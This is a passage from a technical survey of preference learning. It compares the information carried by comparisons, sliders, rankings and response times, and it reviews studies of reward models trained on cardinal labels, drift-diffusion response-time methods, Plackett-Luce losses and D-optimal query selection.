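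The calculation counts only information about the best position on one line. It favours comparisons by assuming that all their information is about that position, and favours sliders by assuming that people drag them as carefully as the model predicts. It also assumes that the program uses all the information in each answer, but the formula of Mikkola and colleagues extracts at most 0.06 bit from a slider answer. By that program's own accounting, even a comparison between options 1 unit apart would provide more information.

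Scale feedback has a smaller margin for extra time. With the scatter that Wilde and colleagues assumed for people, a scale answer carries about 0.9 bit and a plain choice about 0.55, so the scale answer can take about 1.6 times as long before it yields less information per second. If a choice between photographs takes 2.8 seconds, a scale answer can take up to about 4.6 seconds. With the steadier simulated users, the ratio would be about 2.6.

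The margin grows when people have to watch something before answering. If each pair involves 10 seconds of video and choosing takes 3 seconds, a scale answer breaks even at about 21 seconds in total, which leaves 11 seconds for placing the slider. Asking for strength of preference therefore makes most sense when looking at the options takes much longer than answering.

Few experiments have given people a fixed amount of time instead of a fixed number of questions. In one, a case study in *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds*, an expert planned radiation treatment for three past cases of cervical cancer, with 30 minutes to find each plan. The plan had to deliver a high dose to the tumour and a low dose to five healthy regions. On a scale where 1 matches the plan doctors had approved, plans found by setting limits with sliders averaged 1.11,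 compared with 0.80 for both pairwise comparisons and partial rankings, and 0.82 for full rankings.

The gap is large, but it comes from one person, and the methods also used different rules to choose which plans to show. Medical planning suits limit-setting unusually well, because doctors already think in doses and know which ones are unacceptable. When the team reran its simulations, counting each kind of answer as taking roughly its measured time, setting limits scored 0.97 on radiation planning and comparisons scored 0.77. On steel truss design, both methods scored 0.97.

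## Reward models trained on richer labels

Two written answers have no continuous range between them, so people who label a language model's answers can't use a slider the way a photographer can to adjust brightness. They can still say how strongly they prefer one answer or rank several, and the program can record how long they took to choose. Researchers have trained reward models on all of these labels.

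### Two developers who agree on every answer

In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove that a training method that learns only from rankings of answers cannot always find the language model its developer would like best. The proof needs only two prompts and two models. Suppose one prompt asks for a child's dose of a painkiller and the other for a birthday poem. Model A gives the right dose and a flat poem, while model B gives a wrong dose and a lively poem. A developer who runs a clinic's website and another who runs a greeting-card shop both prefer the right dose and the lively poem, so their comparisons are identical. But the clinic's developer wants model A, and the shop's developer wants model B. A training method that receives the same data from both must return the same model, so one of them doesn't get the model they want.

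Further comparisons between answers to the same prompt don't help, because the two developers would agree on those as well. The data don't show how much each improvement is worth. If the right dose is worth 100 units to the first developer and the better poem is worth 0.2, model A is much better for that developer. Usage logs could show how often people ask about medicine, but not how much a wrong dose matters.

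The theorem applies only when the developer has to accept a worse answer to one prompt to get a better answer to another. If some available model gives the better answer to both prompts, ranking the answers to each prompt is enough to choose that model. Whitfill and Slocum checked whether such trade-offs occur in practice. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model, and tracked the loss on 100 validation examples. The average loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with.

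The developer could also answer an ordinal question, such as whether correcting the dose matters more than improving the poem. The answer would settle this example without any amounts. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers only comparisons between answers to the same prompt.

The proof also assumes that people answer without error. If they make errors, the pattern of errors could in principle supply the missing values. Whitfill and Slocum object that real datasets usually contain only one comparison of each pair, which leaves no pattern to observe. A reward model can partly get around this by pooling similar pairs. Their other objection, which is harder to answer, is that the Bradley-Terry model measures how reliably people choose the better response, not how much the choice matters. Nearly everyone would choose a response without an obvious spelling mistake over the same response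 with one, and nearly everyone would choose sound medical advice over dangerous advice, so the model would give these two improvements the same size.

### Putting a price on an improvement

Whitfill and Slocum obtained the missing values by collecting scale feedback in the form of money. Five annotators looked at pairs of answers and stated how much they would pay to get the better one, though no money changed hands. The more than 25,000 pairs came from a dataset by Anthropic and from Chatbot Arena, where users compare chatbots. In one pair with a high value (6.34), the worse answer to a question about data structures was a spreadsheet error message. In a pair with a low value (0.13), both answers explained the term "nuclear family", but one was more formal and informative.

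Annotators reported that giving an amount as well as a choice took roughly 6% to 10% longer than choosing alone, so the amount only has to make each answer about a tenth more informative to save time.

In DPO, an answer's reward measures how much more probable training has made it. Standard DPO widens the reward gap between the better and worse answer in every pair. The cardinal version instead tries to make the gap match the stated size of the improvement.

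In the first experiment, two models differed on only three prompts, so annotators could also say which model they preferred as a whole. Over 401 cases, the cardinal version favoured the annotators' choice 90% of the time and standard DPO 83%. The two methods agreed in 353 cases, so the amounts made no difference there. In the other 48, the cardinal version was right 44 times and standard DPO 16 times, counting ties as right for both.

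The second experiment used an existing reward model to label about 200,000 pairs and to grade the results. The cardinal version of DPO achieved a 50% higher average reward than standard DPO, and did better after 2,000 training steps than standard DPO after more than 14,000. Whitfill and Slocum infer that labels recording the strength of a preference would be worth collecting even if developers could collect only a tenth as many. This seems too optimistic, because 2,000 steps is about a seventh of 14,000, not a tenth, and the labels were exact differences in reward, which no annotator could supply.

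The third experiment trained on the real amounts.

| Measure | Standard DPO | Cardinal version |
|---|---|---|
| Produces the preferred answer | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, weighted by importance as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

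The amounts shifted the model's correct answers toward pairs that mattered more, at the expense of style, without noticeably increasing the number it got right. The theorem would lead us to expect this, but the differences are small, and the gain on Arena-Hard starts from a very low base.

The standard objection to asking people how strongly they prefer one option is that their answers are noisier than simple choices. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons for this reason. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) tested labels of preference strength on MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowd workers compared answers to 5,323 prompts and marked each preference as slight or clear. Using these labels raised a reward model's score on the benchmark RewardBench 2 by 0.6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Kaufmann and colleagues attribute the weak result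 to noise in the labels and to the uneven split between slight and clear preferences, which limited how many comparisons the method could use.

Whitfill and Slocum answer that money is a familiar scale, and that amounts improved the choice of model in their first experiment despite any noise in them. They also prove that, with enough data, training on amounts always finds the preferred model. Random noise averages out over many labels, whereas no number of error-free comparisons would distinguish the two developers. But their proof assumes that stated amounts equal true values. An annotator who doesn't notice that a dose is wrong will assign no value to correcting it, and more labels from similar annotators would not fix the error.

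They also argue against the Bradley-Terry model on the grounds that the stated amounts cluster more tightly than a logistic curve would. This argument is weaker because the model describes the noise in each choice, not how differences in utility are spread across a dataset.

### Why a slow choice suggests a near tie

Response times may reveal how strongly annotators prefer one option without giving them extra work. The usual explanation is the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which a person accumulates evidence until there is enough to decide. The total starts at zero and drifts toward the better option at a speed d, the difference in utility, while random noise pushes it both ways. The person chooses one option when the total reaches a and the other when it reaches −a. If d is large, the total usually reaches the better option's threshold quickly. Near a tie, the total drifts little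 and noise mostly determines which threshold it reaches, so the choice is slow and unreliable.

The model gives

P(better option chosen) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2ad))

average decision time = (a/d) × tanh(ad).

The first formula is the Bradley-Terry model with utilities multiplied by 2*a*. A larger *a* describes a more cautious person, who decides more slowly and makes fewer errors. The table sets *a* to 1.

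| Difference in utility, d | Chance of choosing the better option | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 0.9997 | 0.25 |

When the difference rises from 2 to 4, the choices barely change, but the decision time halves. Decision times are therefore most useful for strong preferences, where choices give the least information about strength.

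Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, use this to estimate d/a. They count a choice of the first option as 1 and of the second as −1, then divide the average choice by the average decision time. If someone picks the first option ten times out of ten, the estimate is 4 with an average time of 0.25 and 2 with an average time of 0.5, a difference that the choices alone could not reveal.

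Li and colleagues tested the method on three datasets of people's choices and response times. For each participant, they fitted a drift-diffusion model and used it to simulate a search for that person's best option. Each search had a fixed budget of answering time, not a fixed number of questions. On all three datasets, the search recommended the wrong option less often when it used response times as well as choices. For near ties, response times added little but did no harm. Because the fitted model generated the answers, these simulations show how much response times would help if people behaved as the model assumes. Li and colleagues warn that response times may be unreliable in crowd work, where attention varies.

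Their estimate also averages repeated answers to the same question, which datasets for language models seldom contain. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, avoid the need for repeats. They first fit two rough models, one that predicts the difference in reward for a pair and one that predicts the decision time. They then train the final reward model to minimise the average of

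(Y − (T − t) × ρ − r × t)².

Here Y is the choice (1 or −1), T the recorded time, t the predicted time, ρ the rough estimate of the reward difference, and r the difference to be learned.

The term (T − t) × ρ reduces the effect of errors in the rough models on the result. If the predicted time is 10% too long, the learned difference would be about 9% too small without this term. With the term, the learned difference is off by only about 1% when the rough reward estimate is also 10% too high. Statisticians call this property Neyman orthogonality.

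Sawarni and colleagues prove that the error from choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, but only polynomially when the system also uses response times. By their variance formulas, with a set to 1, a system using choices alone needs about 190 times as many answers to measure a reward difference of 4 as precisely as one that also uses response times. For a difference of 1, it needs only 1.8 times as many.

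The team's largest test used Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of about 500,000 examples of computer-generated images. Their method had a lower error than training on choices alone. But an existing scoring model supplied the true rewards, and a drift-diffusion model generated both the choices and the times. The test therefore does not show whether real response times follow the formula.

### When response time fails

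Response time may be a poor measure of preference strength for written answers, because a long answer takes longer to read than a short one, however strong the preference. Sawarni and colleagues acknowledge that in language tasks the time before deliberation begins may depend on the text.

Kaufmann and colleagues designed ResponseRank for signals as unreliable as this. They assume only that faster choices tend to reflect stronger preferences within a group of similar comparisons, such as those by one annotator. ResponseRank sorts each group from fastest to slowest and fits a Plackett-Luce model to that order. Each item in the ranking is a whole comparison, and its score is the learned difference in utility between the winner and the loser. A dummy item with a score of zero goes last, which pushes the model to give each winner a higher utility than its loser. If a group contains only one comparison,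 the method is the same as fitting a Bradley-Terry model.

This resembles the ordinal solution for the two developers, because the program learns which preference is stronger but never by how much. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a 1955 result that, under reasonable assumptions, the order of differences determines a utility function apart from its zero and its unit. Knowing the strength of preferences can also help predict order. If A beats C by a lot but beats B by only a little, then B is better than C, even if nobody has compared the two directly.

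In simulations with artificial response times, ResponseRank needed 61% to 83% of the data to match a Bradley-Terry model trained on all of it. With the real response times in MultiPref, it performed poorly, even with comparisons grouped by text length. Those times included the time annotators spent filling in strength marks, categories and justifications. Response times might work better if annotators only had to choose a response.

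Agreement between annotators was a much better signal. Four people had judged each pair in MultiPref, and the team treated a unanimous preference as stronger than a split one. The resulting model scored 3.0 points higher on RewardBench 2 than the Bradley-Terry model, averaged over 30 runs, and matched that model's final score with about 30% fewer pairs. If a dataset already contains several judgments of each pair, this gain requires no extra labeling. Otherwise, a developer would have to pay four people to judge each pair, and the experiment did not test whether having them judge four different pairs would work better.

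Some of the benefit on MultiPref's own test set came from the training method rather than the signal. Even a random order of strengths beat the main Bradley-Terry baseline there, apparently because the ranking loss reduced overfitting. The random order brought no such improvement on RewardBench 2, so the gain from agreement on that benchmark is more convincing.

### Ten pairs from one ranking

A ranking of K answers implies K(K − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so a ranking of five gives ten. A developer can train on these with an ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, which is called rank-breaking. But the ten comparisons are not independent. Some follow logically from others, and if the annotator misreads one answer and wrongly ranks it first, all four comparisons that involve it may be wrong.

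If the five answers are equally good, the Plackett-Luce model gives every order a probability of 1/120, or 6.9 bits. The split version ignores the overlap between pairs and treats the ranking as ten separate judgments, so it multiplies ten probabilities of one half and gets 1/1,024, or 10 bits. This gives the ranking too much weight and makes the system too confident. It does not bias the estimates on average, because each pair still follows the Bradley-Terry model under the Plackett-Luce model.

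In theory, the Plackett-Luce loss is better when data are plentiful, but splitting rankings into pairs worked better in simulations by Lee and colleagues. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs, 2026) compared the two losses in robot learning, where a simulated arm had to open a drawer, close a door or press a button. The reward model learned from rankings of three, four or five camera images, ordered by how close each was to success. The rankings came from GPT-5.6 Luna, a model that accepts images and text, rather than from people, so they don't include the effects of fatigue, and their errors may differ from human ones.

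In each of 182 rounds, the judge answered four questions about randomly chosen images. The table shows success rates after training, averaged over five runs.

| Feedback | Pairs implied per round | Drawer | Door | Button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pairs | 4 | 89% | 39% | 38% |
| Single pairs, with a written analysis first | 4 | 92% | 39% | 28% |
| Rankings of three, Plackett-Luce | 12 | 74% | 40% | 22% |
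| Rankings of three, split | 12 | 83% | 44% | 36% |
| Rankings of four, Plackett-Luce | 24 | 86% | 48% | 41% |
| Rankings of four, split | 24 | 84% | 52% | 45% |
| Rankings of five, Plackett-Luce | 40 | 81% | 54% | 26% |
| Rankings of five, split | 40 | 89% | 47% | 7% |
| True reward, no judge | – | 86% | 100% | 88% |

The largest gap between the two losses was on the button task with rankings of five, 26% against 7%. Neither this gap nor any other was significant after correction for the nine comparisons tested. With five runs per cell and standard errors of up to 22 points, the experiment could have missed a real difference.

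A ranking of five implies ten times as many pairs as a single comparison, but using rankings of five did not raise average success across the three tasks. Success averaged 55% with single pairs, 54% with rankings and the Plackett-Luce loss, and 48% with rankings split into pairs. Katkuri and colleagues emphasise that at least one ranking size was competitive on each task, but picking the best of three sizes after seeing the results favours rankings. Training on the true reward gave far higher success on the door and button tasks, so the judge's errors may have limited the results more than the form of its answers did.

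The team also tried one ranking of three per round on the drawer task. Success was 49% with the Plackett-Luce loss and 55% with splitting, compared with 89% for single pairs, which used four times as many calls to the judge.

Other robot studies are more favourable to rankings. HALO, a method from Katkuri and colleagues, learns a navigation reward from ranked sets of actions, and it outperformed hand-written rewards in trials with a real robot. That comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from using rankings and how much came from learning the reward instead of writing it by hand.

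### Choosing better comparisons

Katkuri and colleagues drew every image at random, as many experiments with richer labels do. A developer could instead keep the plain comparison and choose the pairs more carefully. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, tested eight selection rules for reward models. The best was D-optimal design, which comes from classical statistics. It treats the reward as a weighted sum of features computed by the network's last hidden layer, then picks the set of pairs that maximises

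det(sum of p(1 − p) × v vᵀ).

Here v is the difference between the two answers' features, p is the predicted chance that the first answer wins, and det is the determinant, which is large only if the pairs provide information about every feature.

Suppose answers differ only in length and accuracy. Ten pairs whose answers differ only in length give a determinant of zero, because they provide no information about the weight on accuracy. Five pairs whose answers differ by one unit in length and five by one unit in accuracy give a determinant of 1.56 if every outcome is a coin flip. If the program can predict each outcome with 98% confidence, the determinant drops to about 0.01.

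The team used three open language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters and two of Anthropic's datasets. In each round, a program drew 500 prompts with ten answers each, giving 22,500 possible pairs, and chose between 125 and 1,000 of them for labelling. For the same number of labels, reward models trained on pairs chosen by D-optimal design ranked new answers more accurately, and varied less between runs, than models trained on the least predictable pairs or the pairs with the largest predicted difference. D-optimal design did better still with small batches and frequent retraining. Comparing answers to different prompts also improved efficiency for all eight selection rules. An existing reward model supplied every label, so the experiments don't account for human fatigue or any extra difficulty people might have with the selected pairs.

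In simulations by Li and colleagues, a rule that favoured near ties did worse than one that ignored preference strength when both had the same total answering time. Near ties took longer to answer, and the program could not reliably identify the useful ones until it had learned most of the objective.

Choosing queries carefully also works with richer labels. In *Comparing Few to Rank Many*, Thekumparampil, Hiranandani and colleagues (2024) used D-optimal design to choose which sets of answers to rank. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten answers from 100, so their program examines a random sample of sets at each step. They report that, with simulated feedback on Nectar, a dataset with seven answers to each question, the method reduced the number of rankings needed by an order of magnitude. Rankings of three answers also gave fewer errors than the same number of pairwise comparisons.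 On two collections of search results that came with full rankings, the chosen sets beat random ones at every set size tested. The benefits of better queries and richer labels can therefore add up.

*Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design* (Schacht, Sheebaelhamd et al., 2026) applies the idea to winner feedback, in which a user picks the best of K images. Its program writes prompts for the image generator so that each choice reveals as much as possible about the user's taste. The program plans the questions before it has any data on that taste, so it assumes that each image has a 1/K chance of winning. In tests with synthetic users and a language model in place of people, it needed fewer questions than random selection.

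The choice of comparisons can also change which objective the system learns. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that when no Bradley-Terry model fits the data exactly, training finds the closest one, with each pair weighted by how often it appears. They also show that learning is faster when the comparisons link the options well, and when the differences between options are large.

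The weighting of pairs can change which item the fitted model ranks first, as with the three photographs whose Condorcet and Borda winners differed. A beats each of B and C with probability 0.51, and B beats C with probability 0.99. If the dataset contains all three pairs equally often, the fitted model puts B first. If a selection rule skips B against C because the result is so predictable, only the two pairs that A narrowly wins remain, and the model puts A first.
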